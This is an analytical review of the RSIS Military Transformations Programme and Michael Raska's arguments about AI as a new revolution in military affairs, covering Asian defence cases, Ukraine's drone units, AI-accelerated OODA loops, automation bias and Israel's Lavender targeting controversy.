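# The RSIS Military Transformations Programme on AI in Warfare and Its Governance

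## The programme, its researchers and the debate it joined

The Military Transformations Programme is a research group in Singapore that studies how armed forces develop, adopt and govern new technology. It belongs to the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS), a think tank and graduate school within Nanyang Technological University. The programme's researchers write about artificial intelligence (AI) in war, as well as drones, quantum technology, outer space and arms control, usually with a focus on Asia.

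The programme is older than RSIS, which became an autonomous school of the university only in January 2007, according to the front matter of Bitzinger's *The Defence Industry in the Post-Transformational World* (2008). RSIS dates the programme to 2003 on its *Military Transformations Programme* page. The programme began at the Institute of Defence and Strategic Studies (IDSS), now one of the school's constituent units. The institute's first newsletter (IDSS, 2004) listed a "Revolution in Military Affairs (RMA) Programme" among its new research groups. This was very probably the present programme under an earlier name, since the date and subject fit so well.

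A revolution in military affairs (RMA) is a change in technology, organisation and doctrine large enough to alter how wars are fought. Around 2003 many strategists thought that computers and precision weapons were bringing one about, and Singapore had a practical stake in the question. RSIS's *The Economics of Singapore's RMA* (2004) dealt with the country's plan to turn its forces into a "Third Generation" military. In July 2005 Bernard Loo's *U.S. Military Transformation* discussed the similar American project and the 1991 Gulf War, which had done much to inspire it.

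The programme now has three priorities. The first is military innovation, with a horizon of 2040. The second is military-strategic competition, which involves comparing the strengths and weaknesses of armed forces and studying how new technology affects regional stability. The third is governance and norms, where staff follow arms control, non-binding rules, talks between states and the application of international law. Governance has had a good deal of recent attention. The programme's annual conference in November 2024 was about arms control, and in February 2025 RSIS listed a three-day Asia-Pacific consultation on autonomous weapons and the law of war among its events.

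### The researchers

Richard Bitzinger led the programme from 2012 to 2018 and was a senior fellow at RSIS from 2006 to 2021, according to a profile by the research organisation ORCA. His main subject was the arms industry, especially in Asia. His book *Arming Asia* (2017) is about technonationalism (the pursuit of home-grown technology as a matter of national strength) and its effect on local arms makers. He and Michael Raska edited *The AI Wave in Defence Innovation* (2023), a volume on different countries' military AI strategies and capabilities.

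Raska developed most of the ideas examined in the following sections. He took his doctorate at the National University of Singapore, and his first book, *Military Innovation and Small States* (2016), was about how small countries change the way they fight. By March 2019 he was coordinating the programme. He has also held a non-resident fellowship at The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, a Dutch think tank. When the centre announced his appointment, it described him as an adviser to GC REAIM, an international commission on military AI.

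Both that announcement and RSIS's staff profile of Raska mention his research and teaching for Singapore's Ministry of Defence, its Defence Science and Technology Agency and every branch of its armed forces. This connection is relevant to readers of his work on Singapore, but it does not show what he was free to write or that his work was slanted.

Raska's present post is unclear. In January 2026 RSIS still listed him as an assistant professor in the programme. By July 2026 his name was missing from the programme's staff list, though the same page still listed his publications. In October 2026 the Center for Security Studies at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, published his *Caught Between* (2026) under his name with no job title. He may have left RSIS or moved within it, or the list may be incomplete.

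Manoj Harjani appears as coordinator on the July list. He writes mostly short pieces on the diplomacy of new weapons: the first talks between China and the United States on AI, the AUKUS technology pact between Australia, Britain and the United States, and the international summits on military AI. Mei Ching Liu, an associate research fellow, focuses more on legal questions. In one paper she examines whether a maritime drone counts as a warship or a weapon, and in another, from June 2024, she argues that the rules for military AI have to cover more than autonomous weapons.

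### What kind of evidence the publications are

These researchers publish in several forms, some more closely checked than others. Other specialists read a peer-reviewed article, such as Raska's in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*, before it is published and can demand changes or reject it. Editors commission and select the chapters of an edited book, and how closely the chapters are checked depends on the editors and the publisher. RSIS describes its working papers as preliminary. A policy note condenses an argument for officials and usually has little room for evidence.

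RSIS Commentaries and newspaper columns come out fastest and offer the least support for their claims. Phua's *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a typical Commentary, has the standard notice that its author's views are his own, not the school's official position. A Commentary by Harjani or Raska therefore represents only its author's position. The programme has no collective doctrine on military AI, and it would be a mistake to infer one from its members' opinion pieces.

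The length of the publication lists can also mislead, because some entries repeat the same author's argument and so don't corroborate each other. Raska's piece on Israel's use of AI ran in *The Straits Times* on 18 April 2024 and as an RSIS Commentary five days later. His idea of an AI-driven decision cycle appeared as an article in an air power journal in 2024, a Commentary in January 2025 and a policy note that April.

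### The terms

Military AI means AI that armed forces use for any purpose, from logistics and intelligence to choosing and striking targets. Public debate tends to focus on targeting. In *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026), James Black, a researcher at the American policy institute RAND, looks beyond targeting to AI's strategic effects on defence.

The range is plain from what an air force might do with it. Raska's *The AI Wave in Military Affairs* (2022), a chapter that grew out of a Japanese defence symposium, mentions software that predicts when an aircraft part will fail, runs training simulations, sifts surveillance data, detects cyber-attacks or acts as a "virtual backseater", working a plane's sensors and navigation so that the crew has less to do. He borrows a six-part classification from a 2020 RAND study:

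- computer vision, which detects and classifies objects in images;
- language processing, which can extract intelligence from speech and text;
- expert systems, which recommend actions from rules and data;
- planning systems, which schedule forces and allocate them to targets;
- machine learning, which improves with data and can find tactics that nobody has written down;
- robotics and autonomous systems, which combine some or all of the others.

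The categories overlap a good deal because machine learning is a method and most of the others are tasks that people now use it for. The list also predates the general-purpose language models of the past few years, which do several of these tasks at once. It still serves its purpose of showing that weapons are only a small part of military AI.

Much of this technology is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses, and commercial firms often develop it. Software that sorts holiday photographs by content is similar to software that finds vehicles in drone footage. Raska describes technology that moves from the civilian market to the armed forces as "spun on", the reverse of the older spin-off, in which military inventions were sold to civilian buyers.

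Two further terms are easy to run together. A decision-support system is software that analyses information and recommends options or targets, while a person formally decides. A lethal autonomous weapon system, in the usual meaning of the term, is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Suppose a drone is circling over a road that enemy supply trucks use. With decision support, the software picks out a truck in the video, marks it on a screen and recommends a strike, and an officer says yes or no. With an autonomous weapon, the crew gives the drone an area and a description of the trucks, and it finds one and hits it before anyone has looked at that truck. The camera, the recognition software and the warhead could be identical in both cases. The difference is whether a person makes a decision about this particular target. (The word "formally"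 matters, because an officer who approves every recommendation within seconds is still, on this definition, the one who decides.)

Most of Raska's work depends on the term "military innovation", which means a change in how an armed force fights, organises or plans, as distinct from buying new equipment. An army that issues drones to its existing units to improve observation has modernised, whereas one that breaks up those units and rebuilds its tactics around the drones has innovated. In *The SAF After Next Incarnation* (2019), a Commentary on Singapore's forces, Raska concluded from earlier cases that technological breakthroughs alone do not guarantee successful innovation. In 2026 Raska criticised Western militaries for often confusing modernisation with innovation, and warned that adding AI to existing ways of fighting may only let them do the same things faster.

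Raska's colleagues may not all use the word so strictly. RSIS describes the programme's work on military innovation as the study of how disruptive technologies lead to new armaments and equipment, which may in turn bring new capabilities. That description starts from hardware, which Raska says is not enough on its own.

### Five rounds of the RMA debate

Raska insists on the distinction because of the history of the RMA idea. The usual definition, as given in an article in Military Strategy Magazine, requires new organisations, new weapons or technologies, and new doctrines for the use of force to converge. Raska divides the debate about the information-technology RMA into five phases. He set out the scheme in 2011 in "Five Waves of RMA Theory", published in the Singapore Armed Forces' journal, but the account below follows his 2022 chapter.

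The idea began in the Soviet Union, where strategists developed the concept of a "Military-Technical Revolution". Raska dates this to the early 1980s, but Watts (2011), in *The Maturing Revolution in Military Affairs*, puts the start of their discussion in the mid-1970s, so the starting date is uncertain. The Soviet strategists predicted that precision munitions, wide-area sensors and computerised command would together change the conduct of war. Each is useful alone, but in combination they let a force find a target far behind the front, pass its position to a weapon and hit it before it moves.

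The Americans took up the idea in the early 1990s, just after the Soviet Union collapsed. According to Watts, the Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon's unit for long-range comparison of military power, began circulating a study in 1992 by Andrew Krepinevich, then an army lieutenant colonel, that explored whether the Soviet theorists had been right.

The third phase, in the middle and late 1990s, was enthusiastic; Raska calls it "technophilic". In 1996 William Owens, an American admiral, proposed a "system of systems" that could identify, track and destroy targets across a theatre of war or even the globe. Bitzinger later recalled that it had become fashionable, "almost obligatory", to acknowledge the information-technology RMA when talking about the future of war.

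"Defence transformation" followed in the early 2000s, when the Pentagon under Donald Rumsfeld made it official policy to rebuild the armed forces along these lines. This gave the theory something like its first trial, though Raska calls the investigation only partial. The Singapore institute set up its own programme at this time and put the RMA in its name.

Doubts emerged from 2005, as American forces fought insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan and the promised transformation proved of limited help. Raska draws on two critics from 2006. Lawrence Freedman, a British historian of strategy, thought a slogan that could justify virtually every defence proposal was a sign of disorientation. Kevin Reynolds thought budgets and unrealistic wish lists drove the idea more than strategic logic did. Other sceptics pointed out that the enemy adapts, which enthusiasts had tended to leave out. By 2008 Bitzinger,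 at RSIS, was writing about a "post-transformational" world.

Raska concludes that practice over the whole period followed a path "distinctly less than revolutionary". Armed forces made incremental, often nearly continuous improvements, mostly by fitting digital technology into existing ships, aircraft and vehicles. Some concepts matured, including network-centric warfare, which links scattered units through shared data. But armed forces rarely made large changes in technology, organisation and doctrine at the same time, and their ambitions nearly always exceeded the available technology, organisations and money.

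Raska's account seems broadly right about the promises but less secure about the change itself. His five phases are periods in a mostly American debate, and the tone of that debate can change while procurement and training continue much as before. His chapter also doesn't set a threshold at which many small improvements would amount to a revolution. Watts, looking at the same decades in 2011, still called the revolution "maturing" in his title, which suggests that it was slow, whereas Raska sees it as mostly disappointing.

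Either reading gives a reason to be cautious about claims of a new wave. Raska makes such a claim himself, arguing that AI has set off a sixth wave since the mid-2010s.

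## Why Raska expects AI to change armed forces, and what this means in Asia

Raska published his case for a sixth wave in the *Journal of Strategic Studies* in 2021 and restated it in his 2022 chapter. He describes four decades of predictions that fell short, but gives three reasons why this one should fare better: the United States now faces a rival that can carry out its own AI-driven RMA, commercial firms develop much of the technology that armed forces want, and AI is changing what people do in combat.

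### Rivalry with China

In the 1990s and 2000s, the United States had no equal competitor as it pursued its revolution in military affairs. China can now pursue one too, as can Russia to a lesser degree. Raska says this contest is more complicated than the Cold War because the rivals also depend on each other economically. He argues that as the American lead narrows, each side has more reason to seek its next advantage in new technology, which makes AI spread faster.

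Raska writes that the main issue is now whether Chinese or Russian programmes can nullify or at least weaken American gains, rather than whether AI will bring a fundamental break in warfare. If the US Navy used AI to find enemy ships in satellite images within minutes, China could build a similar system and find American ships just as quickly. China could also feed the American software false data to make it misidentify ships. Either response would leave the United States with little extra advantage, despite its better system. Raska thinks the second, a technique called adversarial machine learning, might prove more disruptive than AI itself.

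This is a sensible question for a defence planner, but answering it doesn't settle the older one. Both sides had machine guns in 1914, so neither gained a lasting edge from them, but infantry combat still changed profoundly. States can also compete hard over modest improvements. And Raska hasn't given up the larger claim. *The 4th Industrial Revolution, Military-Civil Fusion, and the Next RMA*, an article in Insight Turkey, quotes him as writing that the AI-RMA "signifies a real disruptive shift in warfare".

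Rivalry is weak evidence for a shift of that kind. The Soviet Union was a peer of the United States when its strategists started the debate, and the improvements that followed were mostly gradual. Governments spend money on AI because they fear falling behind, but that doesn't tell us whether the spending will change how their forces fight.

Even the claim about speed needs some care. Governments have very quickly made adopting AI a goal, and the White House wants the American armed forces to "aggressively adopt" it, but getting it into units is slower. Five years after Raska's article, Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, used autonomous drones as a case study and identified eight bottlenecks between the Pentagon's plans and their fulfilment, even though the American armed forces are the richest in the world.

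### Technology from commercial firms

Raska admits that earlier waves also used some dual-use technology. The Insight Turkey article gives the example of the 1960s microelectronics industry, whose chips and software later went into military products. But Raska thinks the scale has changed. Large arms manufacturers are no longer the only source of important inventions, and the same article puts global commercial research and development at around ten times the military total.

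Because AI comes from the commercial sector, a country that could never develop its own stealth bomber can still buy drones and hire programmers. Raska therefore expects advanced small states and middle powers, such as Singapore, South Korea and Israel, to develop their own specialities.

But buying the technology is easier than making it work in war. Software that recognises lorries in clear photographs has to work on grainy infrared video, over a jammed network, when the enemy is hiding the lorries. Somebody has to collect the military data, connect the software to radios and weapons, and test whether it is safe. Purchasing rules are also a problem. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute, found that AI's characteristics were challenging traditional defence procurement, even as many armed forces came under pressure to buy faster.

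For these reasons, *The 4th Industrial Revolution, Military-Civil Fusion, and the Next RMA* ends much more cautiously than it begins. It forecasts that the effects will probably take decades to appear, that barriers will stay high for smaller and poorer forces, and that highly autonomous armed drones will not spread widely in the foreseeable future. The drone forecast may still hold for the most autonomous kinds. By August 2026, however, Steckler was writing that cheap, semi-autonomous drones were reshaping battlefields in Ukraine and the Middle East, much sooner than the decades the paper had forecast.

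### The human role in combat

Rivalry and commercial supply could speed up the spread of any technology, even one that only slightly improves existing forces. Raska's point about people in combat matters more to his case because it concerns how forces fight. If algorithms shape commanders' decisions and some weapons choose their own targets, then AI has changed the role of people in combat in a way that precision bombs did not.

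However, much of his support for this point consists of predictions. According to the 2022 chapter, algorithms "may" shape decisions, and advanced armed forces are experimenting with combinations of people and machines. In an undated Asia Times article, Raska writes that cyber capabilities in the earlier waves augmented the use of force without altering it, and that the AI wave will differ fundamentally. The early signs he gives include an Israeli intelligence unit that uses machine learning to spot threats in large data sets, and Project Maven, an American system that helps with targeting and planning.

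Human analysts used to do both jobs. The software does them faster and with far more data, which could still be augmentation by Raska's own standard. He later developed the point about speed into his idea of an AI-driven OODA loop, a decision cycle that runs largely without people. If he is right about that, his case for a change in kind is much stronger.

### Conditions for success, and Colin Gray's doubts

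In the 2022 chapter, Raska writes that the technology needs sustained funding, organisational expertise (including large and effective military and commercial research bases) and the institutional agility to put new ideas into practice if it is to succeed. He also quotes Missy Cummings, a researcher on autonomous systems, who warned in 2021 that similar promises had often ended in costly failures.

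Armed forces must also make their systems work together. For software to pass a target from an air force drone to an army missile battery, the two services need compatible data, a shared network and an agreed rule on who may authorise the shot. Raska calls this an ongoing challenge for many militaries.

Evidence from the war in Ukraine strongly supports this last condition. In *Views from Ukraine on Digitalised Warfare*, which the British defence institute RUSI published in November 2026, Noah Sylvia argues that AI and automation have mattered less to Ukraine's operational successes than efforts to join its capabilities into coherent digital systems. He also stresses the need for strong authority over that work. His finding fits Raska's account of implementation, but it makes the name "AI wave" seem less apt, because connecting sensors, commanders and weapons was the central idea of the Soviet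 theorists forty years ago.

The requirement for money is less certain. Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, argues that scarcity pushes America's adversaries towards more lethal choices than well-funded Western procurement allows. He draws on Chinese doctrine, Western procurement documents and strike data for the Lancet, a Russian drone that circles before diving onto its target. Ruzic thinks the American shortfall in military AI is institutional, so he would presumably agree with Raska about agility.

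More seriously, these conditions make the argument hard to test. If AI fails to transform an army, Raska can reply that the army lacked agility. Supporters of Rumsfeld's transformation could have made the same excuse in 2005. To make the argument testable, Raska would have to say roughly how much change he expects, in which forces and by when.

Colin Gray, a strategist whom Raska cites on the earlier RMA debate, thought history gave enough reason for doubt. An article in Military Strategy Magazine quotes him on the "excited advocates of military novelty" who had expected their favourite new "toys" to upset established strategic truths. He thought nuclear weapons might be the one exception. The article, however, accepts that the optimists might be right, but says nobody can be certain until armed forces have tried the technology in battle.

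Gray argues that most forecasts of this sort have failed, so the next one probably will too. Raska accepts the poor record but answers that circumstances have changed. That is a fair reason to expect a different result if the new circumstances affect the result. But rivalry and commercial supply mainly affect how fast AI spreads, while Gray doubted its effects. Raska's reply is therefore incomplete, and a better one would need evidence of what armed forces have done.

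### China, South Korea and Japan

RSIS's *The Contours of Emerging Technologies and Future Warfare* (2022) applied the point about a peer competitor to East Asia. It described China as capable of its own "intelligentised" revolution in military affairs (the Chinese term for a military in which AI automates operations and supports decisions). It said the region also had to deal with North Korea's nuclear weapons and with Chinese weapons meant to keep hostile forces away from Taiwan and the South China Sea. At the end of 2024, RSIS listed *Emerging Technologies, Defence Innovation & Military Change* (2024), with a subtitle about how the AI wave will change warfare in East Asia.

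China's central government has tried to organise the commercial supply of technology. Under its policy of military-civil fusion, civilian and military researchers are supposed to work together from the earliest stages of a project, so that the armed forces do not have to wait for a finished product and then adapt it. In 2017 Beijing issued a plan for joint research in AI, quantum technology and other fields, and created a powerful commission to oversee military-civil fusion.

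A plan of this kind is a statement of intent, and Qi's chapter on China in the programme's own book gives a reason not to assume that it will work smoothly. *The AI Wave in Defence Innovation* (Raska and Bitzinger, 2023) collects studies of the United States, Europe, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea and Australia to find out what influences the adoption of military AI. Qi's chapter, *China's Evolving AI Development*, treats technological change as also social and political. Practices, regulation, industrial networks and infrastructure all have to change along with the machines, and Qi writes that no such transition is linear or smooth.

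South Korea shows that local pressures can matter as much as the contest between great powers. Choi (2026) writes in *South Korean Military-AI Integration* that the country's military is moving quickly from discussing AI to using it. Choi attributes this to North Korea's nuclear and missile programmes, the planned transfer of wartime command over South Korean forces from the United States to Seoul, and a falling population that leaves fewer people to serve. None of these pressures depends on China being a peer of the United States. Raska's three drivers don't include the shortage of soldiers, though it may be the longest-lasting reason for several Asian governments to want military AI.

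Japan's case suggests that new technology may not change military institutions by itself. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Defence Planning* (Hinata-Yamaguchi, 2026), a March 2026 brief by Ryo Hinata-Yamaguchi, who compared Japan and South Korea for the 2023 book, treats AI as essential to Japan's readiness but argues that it must not become the main driver of defence planning. He warns that without reforms to structures, procedures and infrastructure, Japan risks a dangerous disconnect in its capabilities. In a hypothetical case, software could identify an incoming missile in seconds while the chain of approvals still took many minutes.

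Raska is right that AI expertise is largely commercial, but this gives Japan's defence ministry another institutional problem, because it has to attract the firms that have the technology. A commentary from RSIS (2025) argued that the ministry had no choice but to devote more resources to AI and obtain more private support. It called for guidelines on technical requirements and safety to make it easier for companies to join defence research.

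It is uncertain whether these changes will widen the gap between strong and weak forces. In his Asia Times article, Raska expects the gap between "haves" and "have-nots" to grow, because only some militaries will have the vision, money and will to succeed. He adds that this could make it harder for allies to operate together. Yet his point about commercial technology suggests that some smaller countries will catch up. Both forecasts can be right if the countries that catch up are already rich, like Singapore, South Korea and Japan. Cheap drones might also help poorer forces, but large networks that link every service remain expensive. Raska's forecast of a growing gap is plausible, but nobody has yet measured the gap. The country studies only describe how particular states are adopting AI.

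### Singapore

Singapore fits Raska's argument better than most countries. It has a small population, a low birth rate and a conscript army, so it cannot meet a new threat by adding soldiers. That gives it a strong motive to use machines, and it can afford them.

The clearest change so far is organisational. In 2022 Singapore created the Digital and Intelligence Service as a fourth branch of its armed forces, beside the army, navy and air force. It combines military intelligence, cyber defence and information operations, and Raska counts it among the early signs of the AI wave. In his terms, it is closer to innovation than to modernisation, because the armed forces had to reorganise. It is much harder to tell from outside whether the service has changed how the other three branches would fight.

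Singapore's forces also have a command system that matches weapons to targets. Raska explains in his 2022 chapter that, in modern air forces, such systems are meant to combine data from many sensors into one current picture, identify targets and assign each one to the most suitable "shooter", whether an aircraft, a ship or a ground unit. This appeals to a small force because fewer staff officers can handle more targets and fewer weapons are wasted. But staff officers have always matched weapons to targets, so the software alone is only modernisation.

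In 2025 Singapore's defence minister, Chan Chun Sing, announced that from July everyone in basic military training would learn to operate and counter drones. Raska welcomed the decision in *How to Train a Drone Warrior, with Lessons from Ukraine* (2025), which appeared in *The Straits Times* and then as an RSIS Commentary that August. But he thought it would not be enough, and used the example of two Ukrainian drone units to explain why.

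### What Raska takes from Ukraine's drone units

The Nemesis Regiment and Magyar's Birds recruit gamers, software developers and other young civilians with technical skills. Their crews change the drones' payloads, rewrite software and adjust their tactics daily in response to events at the front. Magyar's Birds began as a small reconnaissance team under Robert Brovdi, a former grain trader. It now also runs a supply service that delivers batteries and spare parts within hours. A "league table" ranks drone teams by results, and the best get priority for supplies.

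Raska concludes that military innovation spreads through networks of practitioners rather than orders from above. He reports that Nemesis had flown more than 11,000 sorties and had reportedly destroyed over 1,000 targets and damaged 5,500 more. He adds that the forces under Brovdi's command made up less than two per cent of Ukraine's total but accounted for over a third of confirmed Russian casualties in recent months.

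These figures deserve some caution because units receive supplies according to their scores, which gives them a reason to report high ones. Drone crews also depend on the infantry holding the line in front of them, so the casualties credited to the crews are partly the result of others' work. The commentary is mostly about people and cheap drones, and it mentions AI-based targeting only once, in a list of the equipment that Brovdi's units use. Ukraine is therefore better evidence for Raska's general theory of innovation than for the AI wave.

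Raska also draws the contrast between initiative and directives too sharply. Somebody above the drone teams has to keep the league table and distribute the supplies, and Sylvia found that integration under strong authority mattered most. Russia's first fibre-optic drone, which is immune to jamming, came from a technology accelerator run by volunteers, although Raska presents Russia as the opposite case, an army that adapted through mass production. More likely, inventive crews on both sides find the new methods, and central authorities largely decide how fast everyone else gets them.

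Raska's advice to Singapore allows for some of this. He says it should not copy Ukraine or Russia wholesale, because it lacks Ukraine's wartime habit of improvisation and Russia's industrial capacity. He recommends "innovation battalions" in which engineers and programmers work beside combat troops, and he wants each service to build new methods around drones. The navy might send unmanned vessels into contested waters as active participants. The air force might use swarms to jam or deceive enemy sensors and hide its strike aircraft. The Digital and Intelligence Service might recruit psychologists and anthropologists to help mislead an opponent.

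To support these units, Raska wants commanders who accept failed experiments, closer work with start-ups and universities, and more places where soldiers can test prototypes quickly. He thinks a new group called DARE (Drone Acceleration and Rapid Equipping), which is meant to bring commercial drones into service faster, could be a first step.

The enemy is the hardest part of Ukraine's experience for a peacetime force to reproduce. A Ukrainian crew learns within a day or so whether a new tactic works, because the Russians respond to it, whereas a Singaporean unit has to learn from exercises in which both sides belong to the same armed forces and a failed tactic doesn't get anyone killed. Ruzic treats Ukraine as a distinct wartime system rather than another model of procurement, which is a further reason to doubt that its habits will transfer easily. The test sites and competitions between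 units that Raska describes could supply part of the pressure that an enemy creates, though he offers no example of a peacetime force that has kept up anything like Ukraine's pace.

### Who directs innovation

In October 2026 Raska wrote for ETH Zurich about a more general problem than Singapore's. He said that drones and AI can change within months, while doctrine, procurement and force structures take years to change. He described defence innovation as caught between bureaucracies attached to their old platforms and procedures, and technology companies that increasingly shape the tools, infrastructure and operational ideas of AI-driven war.

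The first of his five priorities is to rethink outdated ideas of warfare, because armed forces may otherwise "bolt AI" onto their existing methods. An army could use AI to plan a tank attack in minutes without asking whether it would now lose too many tanks to cheap drones. Raska thinks Western militaries are especially prone to this because they are organised so heavily around large platforms, hierarchical command and physical destruction. He argues that strategic effects increasingly also come from information, economic pressure and control over networks and supply chains.

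This brings Raska closer to Gray than he was in 2021. If an army can adopt AI and simply do the same things faster, then the technology alone doesn't guarantee a disruptive shift, and one may never happen. Raska had always said that institutions mattered, but in his earlier work they determined who would benefit from a wave of change that was already under way. By 2026 he seems to think they determine whether much change happens.

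Raska's central question is who directs defence innovation, and to what strategic ends. Companies innovate quickly, but they have commercial priorities, and governments can come to depend on them. A firm might raise its prices, drop a product or refuse to support a particular military use. Raska argues that defence organisations must overcome their resistance to change while keeping the authority to decide what they need and which risks are acceptable.

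This will be harder for Singapore than for the United States, because a small customer has less influence over a large foreign supplier. In 2025 Raska proposed "co-creation", in which soldiers shape the requirements as they go along and developers adapt the product in response. Whether this leaves the armed forces in charge will depend on factors such as who owns the data, who may modify the software and whether another company could take over the contract.

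## What happens when AI speeds up military decisions

The OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) is a model of decision-making in conflict that John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, began developing in the 1970s. For example, a fighter pilot sees an enemy aircraft turn, works out what the turn means, chooses a response and carries it out, then observes the result and begins again. Boyd, who had flown F-86 jets in the Korean War, concluded that a pilot who went through these steps faster than the opponent had a decisive edge.

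That is the popular version of Boyd's model. Over the next two decades he made the model more complicated and put orientation, rather than speed, at its centre. Orientation is the step at which people interpret their observations in the light of experience, culture and analysis, and Boyd thought it shaped the other three steps. One pilot may take an enemy's turn for a retreat while another suspects a trap. If it is a trap, the first pilot gains nothing by deciding faster. Boyd also wanted to disrupt the enemy's orientation, because an opponent who no longer understands the fight cannot make good use of speed.

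### Raska's three stages

Raska's policy note *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making* (2025) builds on the fuller version and describes a past, a present and a future form of the loop.

In the human-driven loop of Korea and Vietnam, pilots observed mainly with their eyes, with some help from radar and radio. They relied on training and experience to interpret what they saw. They decided by intuition, doctrine and the rules of engagement (the orders on when a force may shoot), and they acted by hand. Reaction times and the chain of command limited the pace. New technology didn't always help. American Sparrow missiles in Vietnam succeeded less than 12 per cent of the time. The US Navy responded by giving its pilots realistic practice in air combat at its Top Gun school from 1969.

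In today's technology-augmented loop, satellites, drones and radar supply observations in real time, and AI does part of the orientation by combining them and finding patterns. Other software suggests options, and in missile defence it may also carry out the response with little human input. Raska's examples include Ukrainian drones that locate enemy positions without satellite navigation and Singapore's command system, which proposes strikes.

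An anonymous expert told Raska that this arrangement has a weakness, because analysts point their sensors at whatever they already believe they need to know. Faster processing doesn't correct that. An army that expects an attack from the north will send its drones north, find some activity there and become more confident in its expectation, while nobody watches the south.

Raska expects the AI-driven loop to emerge over the next two decades. Sensors and software would report the enemy's moves and try to predict them. Self-learning systems would keep revising their model of the situation, making orientation "computational". Machines would make many decisions with limited oversight and pass them directly to other machines, such as uncrewed combat aircraft, under rules people had set beforehand. People would mostly define the mission and supervise.

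He also calls this a "Super-OODA loop", explaining that "super" refers to its scale and tempo and is not praise. He concedes that the concept is still "largely academic and theoretical". It is therefore not yet evidence that the AI wave is a change in kind.

Software already runs parts of the loop, but nobody has yet shown that it can run the whole loop for an army. White (2026), writing for the US Army War College, describes a "predict-act" pattern, in which a prediction that passes a set level of confidence triggers action without a human decision. His examples are air defences such as Aegis, Phalanx and Iron Dome, and Ukrainian drones that steer themselves through the final attack when the enemy jams their controls. These are narrow tasks, and some of the automation is old. Patriot and Iron Dome have long had fully automatic modes, as Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack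 on Iran* (2026) points out.

### When a minute matters

The case for taking people out of the loop depends on how much time they have. Suppose radar detects a missile 500 kilometres away, approaching at a constant 1.7 kilometres per second. (These figures are illustrative, not Raska's.) The missile arrives in 500 ÷ 1.7, or about 294 seconds. During one minute of human review, it travels 60 × 1.7, or 102 kilometres, and the interceptor also needs time to fly. If five such missiles came at once and a crew reviewed each in turn for a minute, the review would take 300 seconds and the missiles would land before it ended.

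Suppose software recommends striking a building it has classified as a weapons store. The building will still be there in an hour and probably tomorrow, so an analyst has time to find a recent photograph or check whether families have moved in. Some targets are more urgent, such as a mobile rocket launcher that may drive away within minutes. But for most fixed targets, waiting does little harm, so the argument for automation is weak.

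Software is also more likely to be right about a missile than about a person. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people, for which accurate models don't exist. Radar can measure a missile's path, and physics then gives a good estimate of where it will go. Software has no comparable way to work out whether a man who often phones a militant is a fighter or a relative.

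Even air defence can go wrong if the object isn't a missile. *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (Johnson, 2022) describes a Patriot system that misidentified a friendly aircraft in 2003. Its operators failed to correct the mistake, and an American F-18 pilot died. The argument for automation is therefore strongest for defence against fast missiles in airspace where friendly or civilian aircraft are unlikely. People can still decide beforehand when to switch on the automatic mode.

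### How speed could lead to disaster

Raska's argument about risk starts with AI taking over orientation, so that commanders work from a picture assembled by software. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes how this can turn a decision-maker into a supervisor, who keeps the authority to decide but works from information the system has already filtered and ranked. If the system lists ten targets and leaves out a doubtful report about the first, the officer may never learn about the doubt.

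The system's logic is also opaque, so it may give a target a high score without a reason that anyone can examine. At high speed nobody has time to investigate, and people may not try very hard to. Johnson cites studies which found that automation bias, the tendency to defer to machines, is stronger when a task is demanding, stressful and short of time.

An enemy can exploit this by feeding the system false data, for example with decoys or fake signals. The software may then pick the wrong target or misclassify an exercise as an attack. In Raska's final step, forces act on the mistake, which could kill the wrong people or cause an escalation that neither side intended.

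He calls the confusion along the way the "digital fog of war", a phrase from the title of his 2023 newspaper column, *Israel-Hamas Conflict Risks Getting Lost in the Digital Fog of War*. It arises when people cannot check the sources or logic of machine-produced information in time. Ordinary uncertainty in battle often comes from a lack of information, as when scouts have not returned, but in the digital fog a commander may have plenty of information that seems precise. For example, three systems might report the same column of tanks and seem to confirm one another, when all three rely on video from one drone and the tanks are inflatable decoys.

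Raska contrasts this fog with the "friction" described by the Prussian war theorist Carl von Clausewitz, but he overstates the difference. Clausewitz also complained about false and contradictory reports, although a commander in his day could question the scout who brought one.

The last step, escalation, has the least evidence behind it. *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI* (Daniels, 2021) cites a 2020 RAND wargame in which machine-speed decisions led to quicker escalation and the machines struggled to respond to signals of restraint. White draws an analogy to the "flash crash" of May 2010, in which competing trading algorithms erased roughly a trillion dollars in value within minutes. These examples make accidental escalation plausible, but they don't establish how likely it is, because a wargame reflects its designers' assumptions and stock markets differ from armies.

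### Israel's targeting systems

Raska's earlier *Israeli Forces Display Power of AI, but it is a Double-edged Sword* (2024) covers a much harder case than missile defence, but it begins with the night of 13 April 2024, when Israel and its partners intercepted more than 300 drones and missiles from Iran. He credits algorithms that tracked the threats and allocated interceptors in fractions of a second.

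He then discusses Lavender, a database that the Israeli military allegedly used to identify bombing targets in Gaza with minimal human oversight. The allegation came from two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call. The military rejected their account and described Lavender as a tool for cross-referencing intelligence on members of terrorist organisations.

Lavender is a decision-support system, so it belongs to Raska's present stage. People formally approved the strikes, but human control may have meant very little. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare* reports that intelligence officers admitted to spending just 20 seconds on each approval. An officer could read a name and a summary in that time, but could hardly check the intelligence behind them.

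The two sides' accounts partly overlap. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) compares the software to a specialised search engine and asks what vetting followed its initial results. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that the evidence suggests AI was used more for speed than for accuracy. If the 20-second figure is right, the hurry came largely from the number of targets the software produced, which was very different from the pressure on a missile-defence crew.

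Raska's discussion of this is thin. He mentions biased data and unexplained recommendations, and he calls for the "right balance" between human oversight and autonomy. But he doesn't say what that balance would have required for Lavender, such as how much time an officer should have had or what evidence the officer should have seen. He could hardly have settled the facts about a secret system in a short column, but he could have proposed a standard.

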